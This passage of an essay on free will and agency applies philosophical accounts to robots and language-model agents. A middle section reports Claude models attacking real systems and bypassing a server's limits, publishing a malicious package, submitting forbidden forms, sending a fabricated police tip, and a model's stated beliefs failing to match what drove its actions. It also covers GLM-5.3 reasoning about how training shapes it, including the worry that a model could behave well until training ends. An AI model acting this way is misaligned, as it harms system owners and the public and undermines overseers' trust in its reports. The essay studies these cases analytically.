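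However, not knowing an answer yet is different from thinking that nothing determines it. Someone partway through a long division doesn't know the result but doesn't believe it is still open. Blum and Blum have a partial reply. Their machine knows only what it has broadcast, and most of its processing happens elsewhere, so a decision can seem to come from nowhere. That doesn't explain why people would believe in an uncaused decider instead of concluding that they can't see the causes.

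In *The Active Self* (2024, revised 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tries to explain this belief. He assumes that the brain constantly learns to predict what will happen next. It soon learns to predict a rock. It can't predict the individual specks in television static, but it learns to ignore them. A live mouse keeps surprising it, and the mouse's movements matter, so it can't ignore them. Byrnes thinks the brain deals with this by treating surprise as a property of the mouse, just as people treat funniness as a property of a joke. He calls this supposed property vitalistic force.

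People attribute will to an animal or a person even when they can predict the outcome of its movements. Someone watching a friend drink coffee can't predict each motion of her arm, but expects the cup to reach her mouth. Because the watcher can predict the result but not the steps, the friend seems to want that result.

A child who has learned to see others in this way then applies the same idea to her own mind. When a thought appeals to her, her brain searches for ways to make it happen. She can't predict which ideas will come up, but they tend to lead toward the result she finds appealing. Her brain explains this by supposing that something inside her wants the result and causes the ideas. Byrnes first called this supposed cause the homunculus and renamed it the Active Self in January 2026.

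On his account, people find determinism hard to accept because they think of the Active Self as unpredictable in itself, not just hard for them to predict. If a complicated clock surprises them, they attribute this to not knowing how its gears fit together. But they attribute the surprise in their own decisions to the Active Self, and an underlying mechanism would contradict that explanation.

Byrnes relies on introspection, reports of unusual states of mind and scattered evidence from other cultures, so his theory is less well supported than the experiments on authorship, but it explains more of the belief than the other two accounts. He holds that nothing in the world corresponds to vitalistic force, which is right if the force means unpredictability without any cause. But he also thinks that the only reliable way to find out what a person will decide is to run the whole process step by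 step. If so, the intuition is a distorted picture of a real difficulty in predicting the process.

The three theories differ in what they would lead us to expect from a machine:

| | What the self-model represents | Is it accurate? | Would a machine need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky | A will, in the area where the self-model has no rules | No, because the gap is in the model and not in the person | No, but a machine with an incomplete self-model could acquire it |
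| Blum and Blum | Several options, and a calculation that isn't finished | Yes | It would need to represent the options, but not to broadcast its reasoning |
| Byrnes | An inner source of surprising, purposeful thoughts | No, although the thoughts are hard to predict | No, but a machine that learns to predict its own thoughts might acquire it |

### What a planning self-model shares with human will

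A planning self-model most resembles human will in how it represents options. A planner labels states as reachable, and McCarthy wanted robots to think about how many choices they have, as people do. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reports earlier experiments in which people's sense of agency was strongest when different actions led to different outcomes. Similarly, empowerment is zero if every action has the same result.

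But many people also believe that, when they choose, nothing has yet determined which option they will take. A planner doesn't need this belief, since the corridor robot compares left and right equally well without it.

Both people and planners have to work out which events they caused, but a planner shouldn't copy the way people do it. Schreiner and colleagues' participants felt less responsible for their misses, including those they had actually caused. If a robot stopped counting its failures as its own, it would never learn which commands to change. If it took credit for every result it wanted, it would keep repeating commands that did nothing.

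The robot's record of the commands it sent is better evidence, but it can't show what the robot's movements caused. To learn that, the robot would have to send a command on some occasions, withhold it on others, and compare the results.

Lukitsch describes accounts that make effort part of the sense of agency. In these accounts, people feel resistance when an action departs from its goal, and feel most like agents when they overcome it, as when they keep their balance on loose rocks. This conflicts with the simplest comparator model, in which the sense of agency should be strongest when an action goes exactly as predicted.

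Kahl and colleagues' agent has a rough counterpart to this resistance, since its ratings fall when its movements go wrong. The corridor robot has no counterpart. It could include the battery charge each trip uses when it compares the two corridors, but it would treat that charge like any other drawback.

People also struggle against themselves. In one of Byrnes's examples, someone sincerely intends to step into an ice-cold shower and then can't do it. A planner that always carries out its highest-ranked action has no such struggle. It would need to represent one only if another part of it could block its plans.

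**Ownership of motives.** People regard some of their motives as their own and others as intrusions. Byrnes imagines someone trying to quit smoking who notices a thought about a cigarette at the bottom of his father's bag. He takes everything out, gets the cigarette and puts the rest back. This takes planning, but he would probably say that he did it without thinking, and he wouldn't call it an exercise of free will. Byrnes thinks people count a motive as their own if they also like the idea of themselves having it. If they would rather not have it, they call it an urge and treat it as something that happens to them.

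The corridor robot prefers shorter trips but has no attitude toward that preference, so it can neither accept nor disown it. Route planning doesn't require such an attitude. Blum and Blum's machine can at least distinguish its own decisions from outside control. By their definition, a decision it makes under threat of pain or death is still autonomous, because the machine weighs the threat along with everything else it knows. A decision is not autonomous if an outside operator installs a processor whose signals always win the competition with other processors.

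A planning machine could have something closer to an urge if two of its parts had different goals. Suppose an engineer adds a routine to the corridor robot that sometimes takes over the steering to spare the wheels. The robot's planner would benefit from learning when this happens and choosing routes where it happens less often. The planner would then represent the routine as a part of the robot that it has to work around, much as the smoker represents his craving.

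## What language models represent about their own influence

We can ask a language model what it controls, which we can't do with the corridor robot. Suppose a developer asks an AI coding agent to fix a bug. The agent may predict that it will run the tests first, estimate its chance of success at 70%, recognize yesterday's patch as its own work, or foresee that the fix will delete a colleague's data. An agent could do any one of these well and the others badly, so each needs a separate test.

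### Predicting its own behavior

In an influential early experiment, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models about their answers to hypothetical prompts, for example what the second letter would be. One model was trained to predict its own answers and another to predict the first model's answers. If a model knows only what its recorded behavior shows, the second model should predict the first just as well as the first predicts itself. But Llama 3 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on Llama's behavior, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. The models did poorly when the behavior was more complex, such as writing a story.

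The model may simply start working out its answer and read the letter from it. This would give it an advantage over an outsider without requiring a stored description of itself, and it would explain why long answers are harder.

Without special training, the advantage may not appear. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald, 2025) tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. A model's answers about its own knowledge matched its internal probabilities no better than a very similar model's answers did.

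In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four hacking exercises in which Claude models broke into real systems, although their prompts said they had no internet access. Investigators asked one of the models, an internal research model, whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said it would not. In 210 of those 225 it carried on anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it would do.

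This is consistent with the forecast, which was about dealing with a real company, because the model had stated that it wasn't dealing with one. When investigators added a statement to the model's reasoning that the company was real, it backed off every time. The forecast therefore seems to have been right, but of little use to anyone relying on it, because the model so rarely treated the company as real.

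### Judging what it can accomplish

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to estimate their chances of success on tasks. Every model was overconfident, although most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they were more likely to complete from those they were more likely to fail. On tasks with many steps, several became more overconfident as they progressed. Seeing their own past failures helped some models but not others.

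The models' decisions about which tasks to attempt were roughly sensible given their estimates of success, so their poor results came from errors in those estimates. Suppose a job pays $100 for success and costs $100 for failure. An agent that estimates its chance of success at 80% expects to gain an average of $60 per job, but if it actually succeeds 40% of the time, it loses an average of $20.

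### Recognizing its own output

Results are mixed on whether language models can recognize their own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5% of the time. *Know Thyself?* (Bai et al., 2025) found that ten newer models rarely did better than chance, and that only four ever named themselves as the author of a text.

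These tests are about style. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic came closer to testing authorship in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). His main method was to record the internal activity that goes with a concept, add it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and ask whether the model noticed anything. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

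Lindsey then asked the model what word a sentence about a crooked painting brought to mind, and filled in its reply as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey also added the activity for "bread" before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended and make up a reason for it. Adding the activity for some other word didn't have this effect.

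The model therefore seems to check the word against its earlier internal activity as well as the conversation. This resembles the comparator model of human agency. The check can also fail in the same way as the judgment of the students who heard "swan" shortly before their partner stopped the cursor, since the model did not choose the word in either version. It could still reduce the risk of self-delusion when a model has to continue text that somebody else has inserted into its reply.

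### Training agents to predict effects

An agent trained by reinforcement learning often finds out only at the end of a task whether it succeeded. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENVRL*, get more out of the same experience by adding two exercises. In state prediction, the model reads a situation and its own action and predicts the text that comes next. The other exercise is inverse dynamics, which here means recovering the action from text instead of pictures. Training minimizes

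total loss = task loss + λ₁ × state-prediction loss + λ₂ × inverse-dynamics loss

Both weights start at 0.2 for the smaller of two models and shrink toward zero during training, so that the later stages focus on the task.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played in text, and WebShop, a simulated online store. These are the success rates for a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters:

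| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| With state prediction | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| With inverse dynamics | 71.9% | 66.0% |
| With both | 77.4% | 67.0% |

In the store, either exercise alone produced most of the gain, while in the household neither helped much without the other. Results varied by about three or four points between runs, so the 10.2-point gain in the store is much more certain than the 4.6-point gain in the household. When added to a stronger training method and a model with 7 billion parameters, the two exercises raised success from 90.8% to 94.5% in the household and from 75.2% to 76.3% in the store, though the store gain is too small to mean much.

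Better scores don't prove that the agent understands its influence. It practices inverse dynamics on actions it chose itself, so it can sometimes guess the action from its own habits, much as a network could guess the corridor robot's turn from the cart. Wang and colleagues also note that ALFWorld's text often reveals the action.

### Effects on real websites

A language model may represent what a command does without representing whom it affects. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models exploiting a software flaw, submitting real forms, reaching restricted data and getting around limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

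Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* recounts the first of these cases, in which a university's analysis tool gave Claude Mythos Preview an error. The model found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, and found a flaw in that code that let it run commands. It then finished its calculation on the university's machine. It could hardly have done this without a good model of what its commands would do to the server, but its success doesn't show whether it also represented the server as belonging to someone.

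Claude Haiku 4.5 made a simpler mistake about what a button did. Its instructions were to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

The same model sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder while working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in but not submitting forms. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes part of the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". According to Search Engine Journal, the page described no suspect, and Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

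That reading is plausible, and if it is right, the model never represented a detective reading the tip. But a model that represented the form as live and gave no weight to the reader could have written the same words. The website cases don't settle whether the models represented their effects as real. According to the Russian report *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), Anthropic warned that a model's explanations can't reliably establish its motives.

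### Effects on later models

During training, a model's actions also influence what it will become. At least one model sometimes reasons about this.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. Højmark and Newman found examples while reading transcripts of standard tests at the safety lab Apollo Research. Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and the test environments didn't mention training or future models. The model seemed to think it was protecting goals its developers wanted.

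Højmark and Newman still worry, because a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended. Their best guess is that this reasoning developed from reward seeking and metagaming, which is reasoning about how a test or training exercise works. OpenAI has found metagaming so elaborate that its researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training.

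GLM-5.3's reasoning was correct that training can reinforce what a model does. But Apollo was testing the model, not training it, so the reasoning in those transcripts was probably about an influence the model didn't have.

In actual training the influence is real, so Højmark and Newman want researchers to look for such reasoning throughout training, not just in the finished model. They also urge any developer that finds it to say so publicly.

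### Whether the reports match the causes

A language model's description of its own influence may not reflect what drives its behavior, because different processes may produce the description and the behavior. Wegner and Wheatley suspected the same of people.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the models in the hacking incidents had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It had based this explanation on the models' statements about their beliefs, and it withdrew the explanation in September.

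The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Investigators later showed each output from the incident, in isolation, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had identified only 1% as real, attributed 72% to a simulation, and not commented on the rest. The two sets of judgments therefore conflicted on at least half of the outputs.

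Some of that gap is reasonable, because the fresh copies hadn't read a prompt saying there was no internet. But the prompt was false, and realistic outputs should soon have outweighed it. If the model began at 1,000 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and each realistic output was four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, five independent outputs would have brought it to about even odds.

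Changing a stated belief and seeing what the model does is a better test of whether the belief matters. Investigators went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan and edited the record to make the internet look more real. The share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs either way. It stopped uploading by its original route only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

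Mythos 5's recent activity seems to have mattered more than its beliefs. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns after the reminder.

In contrast, the research model's written reasoning did affect its actions. When rerun from the point where it had recognized a real company's name, it backed off within ten actions 5.5% of the time. Inserting a sentence into its reasoning that described the internet as simulated cut this rate to zero, and inserting one that described it as real raised the rate to 100%. In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but attacked because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Evidence that nobody had authorized the attack made the model much less likely to proceed.

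Answers also depended on the apparent audience. 13% of Mythos 5's answers said that real-world harm was possible, compared with 27% when investigators described the question as a private note.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, using a tool that turns it into written descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the descriptions indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions. Even an accurate description would show only that the information was present, not that it affected the attack. To test for an effect, someone would have to add or remove the activity for "this is real", as Lindsey did with "bread", and see whether the model stopped.

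*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) tests what controls an agent's actions without relying on the model's reports. An agent picks one of six actions, and the right one depends on a decisive piece of information in its prompt, such as a reason, a memory or a veto. Jia calls this information the agent's state, although it is text rather than internal activity. Qwen2.5-32B chose correctly 99.8% of the time with this information and 3.7% without it. When Jia replaced it with information from a different event, GPT-5.4-mini followed the replacement in 95.8% of cases and Qwen3-max in 53.3%. A simple check that the information belonged to the current event cut both figures to 3.3%.

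Jia also scored how closely six models' actions followed the relevant information when they had to find the file responsible for a software problem. Given one success and one failure, a predictor that used the model's confidence, among other things, picked out the success 87.3% of the time. Adding the new score raised this to 93.5%. But an agent could get a high score without representing itself, because the score depends only on whether its actions follow the right facts.

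## What accounts of free will require of a machine

Anthropic's investigators could test whether a belief changed Claude's behavior without deciding whether Claude has free will. Free will matters mainly for blame, since most philosophers think moral responsibility requires it. It would also matter for design if an agent needed free will, or a belief in it, to choose well.

### The consequence argument

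The best-known argument against free will in a deterministic machine, the consequence argument, applies equally to people. The argument is that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past, and since neither of those is up to us, our acts aren't up to us either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) presents several versions, including one Peter van Inwagen published in 1983.

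To make this precise, let H describe the whole world long before anyone existed, let L be the laws of nature, and let P be any true statement, such as "the robot turns left today". Van Inwagen writes Np for "p is true, and nobody has or ever had any choice about it". He uses two rules:

- Alpha: if p is logically necessary, then Np.
- Beta: if Np, and N(if p then q), then Nq.

The argument runs as follows:

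1. By determinism, it is necessary that if H and L are true, P is true.
2. So it is necessary that if H is true, then P is true if L is.
3. By Alpha, nobody has a choice about that.
4. Nobody has a choice about H, the past.
5. By Beta, nobody has a choice about whether P is true if L is.
6. Nobody has a choice about L, the laws.
7. By Beta, nobody has a choice about P.

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson gave a counterexample to Beta. Their example is a fair coin that nobody tossed. Nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, since nobody can make a fair coin land heads. The same is true of tails. Beta then implies that nobody had a choice about the coin landing neither heads nor tails, which is false, because anyone could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted this and redefined Np to mean that nobody could have done anything after which p *might* have been false. The coin is then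 no longer a counterexample, because a toss might have come up heads.

### What "could" has to mean

Compatibilists usually dispute how the argument uses "could". On the conditional analysis, a person can do whatever she would do if she tried. She can therefore raise her hand, but she can't change the past or the laws of nature, because she would fail if she tried. On this analysis, the argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false, so the inference rule Beta must be invalid. Incompatibilists reply that they are more confident in Beta than in any such analysis.

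David Lewis gave a better reply in 1981. Suppose determinism is true and a woman keeps her hand down during a vote. If she had raised it, either the past or the laws would have been different, but she would not have *caused* them to be different. So a compatibilist can say that she was able to raise her hand without claiming that she had an incredible power to change the past or the laws.

Lewis's distinction shows where the argument goes wrong. If having no choice about something means being unable to cause it to be otherwise, we have no choice about the past and the laws, but it doesn't follow that we have no choice about our acts. If having no choice about something means being unable to do anything that would require that thing to be otherwise, the conclusion does follow, but a compatibilist can deny that we have no choice about the past and the laws in that sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia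 of Philosophy acknowledges, many people find that denial hard to believe.

A robot that treats its turn as an intervention reasons much as Lewis suggests, because it supposes a break in its own workings without causing one.

The argument's premises are more useful to a designer than its conclusion. A self-model should represent the past and the laws of nature as beyond the agent's control. But if the robot also inferred that it had no choice about turning left, and removed the right corridor from its list of options, it would have no alternatives to compare. Whether anyone could fairly blame the robot depends on which sense of "choice" blame requires, and the argument doesn't settle that.

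### List's three conditions

Some compatibilists give up the requirement that a free agent could have done otherwise. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps it. He proposes that any system, human or artificial, has free will if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action to choose from.
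- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to its actions.

A competent adult signing a contract normally meets all three, and a sleepwalker doesn't.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that anything we can usefully and extensively predict by attributing beliefs and goals to it is an agent. List treats the success of such explanations as evidence of intentional agency, much as a driving license is evidence that someone can drive. He cites research by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that encode places and dates. A critic can point to models that answer the same question differently when the wording changes, which suggests they have no stable beliefs. List regards this as largely an empirical matter.

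His case for alternatives also rests on how people explain actions. When political scientists explain a vote, they assume that the voter had several parties to choose from, compared them and picked one. When a self-driving car runs through a junction, people ask why it did that instead of stopping, which assumes that stopping was an option.

List reconciles having options with determinism by distinguishing levels of description. Suppose a million different states of a robot's circuits fit the description "it is at the junction and has a parcel to deliver", and 600,000 of them lead to a left turn while the rest lead to a right turn. The description of the agent then allows both turns, even though each circuit state allows only one. List holds that the possibilities that matter for free will are those at the agent's level.

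Whether the robot can turn either way depends on how much the description includes. If we add that the robot believes the left corridor is faster and prefers shorter trips, only the left turn remains possible. List would probably reply that being predictable doesn't remove a choice. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict what he will order, but he still chooses his drink. That seems right if "possible" means "on the robot's list of options", but then the list explains why both turns are possible, and the distinction between levels adds little. An incompatibilist can also apply the consequence argument across levels, since the past and the laws of nature fix the circuits, and the circuits fix the turn.

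List counts an intention as causally controlling an action if the agent would have refrained without it and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. In his example, an intention to vote yes meets both conditions, because the voter's arm goes up when he has the intention and stays down when he doesn't. The exact state of the voter's neurons is too detailed to explain the vote, since many slightly different states would have produced it.

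### A thermostat, a chess program and a coding agent

List doesn't credit a thermostat with free will, because its mechanism explains everything it does more simply than saying it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. He treats a basic chess program the same way, because we can explain its play with a rule that maps each position to a move, without mentioning choice. He admits that one could object that this rule still has to refer to the program's goals. McCarthy would have credited the chess program with free will because it compares moves.

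The verdict is less clear for a strong chess engine. Hardly anyone can follow its calculations, and the most useful prediction is that it will play a good move. List accepts that a system may have free will if it is too complex for us to explain in any other way, so the verdict depends on our tools for explaining it. If researchers learned to explain a language model's behavior neuron by neuron, we would lose our evidence of its free will even though the model hadn't changed. List can reply that only the evidence would be different, but then he needs to say more about what the evidence shows beyond our need for a certain kind of explanation.

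A language-model agent fixing a bug runs the tests, edits a file and runs the tests again. The best explanation is that it wants the tests to pass, and it could have deleted the failing test instead. Whether it has causal control depends on which of its states we consider. In Anthropic's tests, what the research model wrote in its reasoning about whether the internet was real changed what it did, whereas Claude Mythos 5's stated belief that its target might be real had little effect.

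*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) describes research on an internal workspace in Claude models whose contents shape the models' plans before they write anything. This supports the view that internal states control what a model does, though these may not be the states the model reports.

A coding agent therefore seems to meet List's conditions for some of its actions. List doesn't say whether any current system has free will. One objection, from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, is that such systems act only when people start and supervise them, so their agency is a collaboration with people. List compares a system waiting for a prompt to a hibernating animal, whose agency is only dormant.

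List's conditions give designers a reason to build agents whose goals and beliefs explain their behavior, because people can understand such agents. The conditions don't require an agent to have any view about its own freedom. They also aren't enough for responsibility, which List says requires moral understanding as well. He thinks great apes probably have free will without being morally responsible.

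### What an agent can intend

Causal control connects an intention to an action, but it doesn't tell us which results the agent intended. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test for that. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would have made some alternative at least as good as what it did. For a policy π, an alternative π′ and an outcome O, the main condition is

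EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with O fixed as it would be under π)

The full definition also requires the smallest set of outcomes and circumstances that satisfies this, which keeps out irrelevant side effects.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the insurance pays $50,000 and the garage was worth $10,000 to him, he gains $40,000 by burning it and nothing by leaving it alone.

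| What we guarantee | Value of burning | Value of not burning | Did Bob intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurance money | $40,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| The loss of Alice's car | $40,000 | $0 | No |

Suppose Bob also wants rain, and believes it will rain whether or not he starts the fire. Guaranteeing the rain would change nothing, so it can't help make not starting the fire as good as starting it. Bob therefore doesn't intend the rain, however much he wants it. Ward and colleagues proved the general result that an agent cannot intend an outcome it believes would be the same whatever it did.

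Whether an agent intends a result depends on its own model of its influence, which may be wrong. If an agent believes that its commands affect only a simulation, it can't intend the damage they do to a real company. This error matters for responsibility, since the law often distinguishes intended results from side effects, but it doesn't excuse whoever built the agent.

Under this definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if its causal graph has a path from its decision, through that outcome, to something it values. A robot that fetches coffee may therefore intend to resist being switched off if it sees resisting as a step toward getting the coffee. Engineers can look for such paths before they build the robot.

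Ward and colleagues study systems whose beliefs nobody can inspect by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the system's behavior changes. GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 gave him advice about aspirin, so it had apparently intended its first answer to get him an ambulance.

The test can mislead. GPT-4 translated some instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence made the danger more salient.

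Both tests check whether the action changes, List's when the intention is changed and this one when the result is guaranteed. An agent could pass the second test without any internal beliefs or desires, so passing it doesn't establish causal control in List's sense. Conversely, we could know that an intention to upload a file caused the upload without knowing what the agent hoped to achieve by it.

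### Acting without an alternative

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a person can be responsible for an act even if he had no alternative. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives an example in which Jones kills Smith with poison, unaware that Black is watching and would have manipulated him into shooting Smith if he hadn't used the poison. Black never has to step in, so Jones seems fully responsible. In the more usual version of the example, Black would have made Jones perform the same act.

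An engineer could do the same to the corridor robot by fitting an override that steers it left whenever its program outputs "right". On a quiet day the program outputs "left" and the override does nothing. The robot can no longer turn right, but its own comparison of travel times still caused the left turn. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* treats the causal structure of such cases as ordinary, since Black is a backup cause, like Billy with his rock.

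List doubts that freedom is possible without alternatives. When Martin Luther was asked to reaffirm or renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church, he allegedly said that he could "do no other". List thinks Luther could have recanted but wasn't willing to abandon his values. That is a good answer about Luther, but it doesn't help with Jones, because Black really has removed his alternative.

The robot's self-model should include the override that prevents right turns, because any plan that needs a right turn will fail. Separately, whether the robot is responsible for turning left depends on what actually produced the turn.

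### Designed agents and manipulation

If freedom depends on being the source of one's acts, we need to know what makes an agent the source. Frankfurt's own answer was that a person acts freely when he acts on desires that he wants to act on. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require the act to come from a process that responds to reasons. The philosopher Derk Pereboom tries to show that no such condition is enough. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets out his four cases. In all of them Professor Plum murders Ms. White for selfish reasons and meets the compatibilists' conditions:

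1. Just before Plum deliberates, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, which ensures that he decides to kill her.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time.
3. Plum's home and community trained him to reason that way.
4. Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

Many people would excuse Plum when neuroscientists press the button. Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, and concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary case either.

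Engineers actually programmed the corridor robot, whereas programming a person is a thought experiment. Three of the cases also have rough parallels in language models. Developers train a model on human writing, adjust its values, and may insert sentences into its reasoning to see what it does.

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkela argue that having been engineered could undermine a robot's responsibility even if it had every ability that moral agency requires. In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) likewise compares design to covert manipulation, because designers determine the beliefs and desires from which a machine chooses. He allows an exception if the design is so general that it has little influence on particular choices. It is hard to say whether language models qualify for this exception, since training influences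 them heavily but gives developers imperfect control over the result.

Compatibilists can reply that manipulation differs from ordinary determinism. Buckareff argues that Plum isn't acting intentionally when the neuroscientists press the button, because the outcome depends on their intention rather than his. He compares this to a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions and then moves the man's body to match. An implant that only carried out Plum's own decisions would be different, because it would have become part of him. By this reasoning, a model isn't the author of an act that investigators guaranteed by editing its thoughts. But Buckareff discusses only the case with the button, so his argument doesn't cover a machine that acts as its engineers programmed it to.

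Other compatibilists object that manipulators bypass a person's ability to form her own values. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes Sally, a gentle woman whose values psychologists replace overnight with a murderer's. Retraining a model that already has settled values might be similar to Sally's case. But the paper also describes Ernie, whom a goddess creates as a zygote because she knows that he will perform a certain act 30 years later. She does all her work before he has any abilities to bypass. A model's first training resembles Ernie's case, except that developers can't foresee the model's acts. Schlosser argues that even Ernie's case differs in a relevant way from an ordinary person's.

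The manipulator's presence can't fully explain the excuse either. De Marco and Cyr imagine Natalie, whose values change as Sally's did, but because of a freak electromagnetic storm. If Natalie isn't responsible, a change in values can excuse someone even when no manipulator caused it. The same problem arises for AI, where training often produces tendencies that nobody intended. It would be strange to hold a model responsible for those but not for the tendencies its developers chose.

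The other kind of reply accepts that manipulated agents can be responsible. Frankfurt held that it doesn't matter where a person's motives came from. The philosopher Michael McKenna starts with the ordinary deterministic case, where he thinks an open-minded person should be undecided, and argues that she should then be undecided about the other cases too. This approach seems to suit designed machines better, because it doesn't have to distinguish good origins from bad ones. It also needn't excuse the designers, since the neuroscientists are to blame for White's death whatever we conclude about Plum.

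The manipulation argument concerns responsibility and gives an engineer little guidance. The corridor robot compares travel times the same way no matter who gave it its preference for short trips. Sekatskaya's account is an exception. She holds that a digital agent changes its own character freely only if the changes fit a stable core of values and higher-order goals, so the agent would have to represent that core to check the fit. But the core would also have come from its developers, so her condition doesn't answer the case of Ernie.

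### Whether a prediction must contain the agent

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, try to define in computational terms what it means to be the source of an act. They imagine John, a cook who makes an omelette with maple syrup one morning because he is thinking of his late Canadian wife. The night before, scientists scanned John and his apartment and put a computer simulation of them in a safe. The simulation correctly predicts that he will make the omelette.

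John may feel that a prediction threatens his freedom if it is ready before breakfast. Krumm and Müller argue that the timing is irrelevant, since the computer would have used the same information if it had finished a day late. (Lloyd's theorem, by contrast, is about how long predictions take.) They focus instead on whether the simulation had to include something equivalent to John's thoughts about his wife. If every successful prediction must include such an equivalent, then in a sense John himself produces the decision wherever a computer reproduces it, an idea they call computational sourcehood.

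Krumm and Müller conjecture that a universal computer, one that can reproduce the output of any program, must simulate most programs step by step. The universal computers in standard textbooks work this way, but the researchers couldn't prove that all of them must. The conjecture is difficult even to state, because "most" and "step by step" need exact definitions, and the programs that allow shortcuts may differ from one universal computer to another.

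The corridor robot fails this test, because an engineer can predict its turns just by checking for a cart. A language model writing a story might pass, but so might a program that scrambles numbers in a complicated way, and nobody would call that an agent. Computational sourcehood therefore can't be enough for free will. It also doesn't answer Pereboom, because a simulation of Plum after the neuroscientists press the button would include his selfish reasoning too.

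If the conjecture is true, a component that reliably forecasts an agent's hardest decisions will usually have to repeat the agent's reasoning. A designer should therefore not count on a small forecaster for those decisions. The conjecture has no direct bearing on blame.

### Libertarians and sceptics

In this debate, a libertarian is someone who thinks that we have free will and that it requires indeterminism. Libertarians would all deny that the deterministic corridor robot is free, but they disagree about what it lacks:

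- On one view, a free agent starts a chain of events without anything causing it to do so. It is hard to see how an engineer could build that.
- On another, a free act has causes, such as the agent's reasons, but they don't guarantee it. A machine might meet this condition if real chance affected its decisions.
- On a third, free acts have no causes at all. A program whose every output has a cause would never act freely.

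A pseudo-random number generator wouldn't satisfy any of them, since the same starting number always gives the same results. A device that measured radioactive decay might supply real chance, although physicists and philosophers still dispute whether quantum events are undetermined. Even then, chance would have to enter at the right point in the decision. Turning right at random on a tenth of quiet days would lengthen the robot's average trip on those days from 40 to 41 seconds without giving it more control.

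Chance doesn't remove the problem of manipulation either. In an example from De Marco and Cyr, manipulators have replaced Paru's values much as they replaced Sally's. Until the last moment, it is undetermined whether Paru will kill one neighbor, kill his twin or faint. She kills the neighbor, and she seems no more responsible than Sally.

Free will sceptics would deny that the robot is free, and most would say the same of its engineers. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't free because factors beyond his control determine what he does. Others, such as Galen Strawson, think that free will is impossible for beings like us whether or not determinism is true, so on their view adding chance to a machine couldn't make it free. A sceptic can still want the robot to have an accurate table of travel times, because correcting the table after workers remove a floor changes where the robot goes, whether or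 not anyone deserves blame for the last crash.
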